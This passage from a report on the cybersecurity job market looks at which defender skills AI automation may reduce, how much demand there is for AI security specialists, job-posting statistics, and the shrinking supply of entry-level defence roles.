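The evidence points to falling demand for some skills, but it does not show that successful defence reduces demand for defenders as a whole. The skills most at risk are those a machine can easily practise and check, such as finding common flaws and sorting routine alerts. Spafford expects more work in designing secure systems, investigating break-ins, resisting social engineering and proving that software behaves as intended. Machines may do part of each job, but people still have to decide what an organisation needs to protect and how much disruption it can accept.

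AI security has its own shortages. 80,000 Hours finds demand most acute for people who can secure infrastructure and hardware or verify compliance with AI agreements, and for the few with long security experience who also understand modern AI well. It is a career guide that encourages people to enter the field, so it may tend to emphasise the openings. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) offers some independent support. It reports that a tracker from the SANS Institute, a security training company, listed hundreds of open AI security jobs in October. That is a small number next to more than 200,000 cybersecurity postings in nine months, so demand for AI security specialists could double without visibly changing the total.

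Demand for AI knowledge is also growing in ordinary security work, though the sources disagree about how fast. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports a doubling in August. CyberSN found AI terms in 14.6% of postings from January to September, slightly less than a year earlier, but the share had reached 20% by September.

80,000 Hours also warns that AI security work can go out of date quickly. Someone who spends six months learning how to jailbreak one model may find that half the techniques fail on the next. But this can keep people employed, because somebody has to redo the work. For example, a new model needs a new probe, and building it probably requires someone who has built one before.

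Experience in finding weak points stays useful longer than knowledge of any one model. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much easier for a security professional to learn about AI than for an AI specialist to learn security, which takes years of practice. Many people get that practice in junior jobs, checking alerts and testing simple systems, but companies are now automating this work. Pogorelec warns that cutting entry-level work could leave fewer people with the experience to lead investigations later. Only 7.3% of the defence postings CyberSN counted in 2026 were entry-level, compared with 24.1% in compliance, so newcomers may have a better chance of gaining experience in compliance than in defence.
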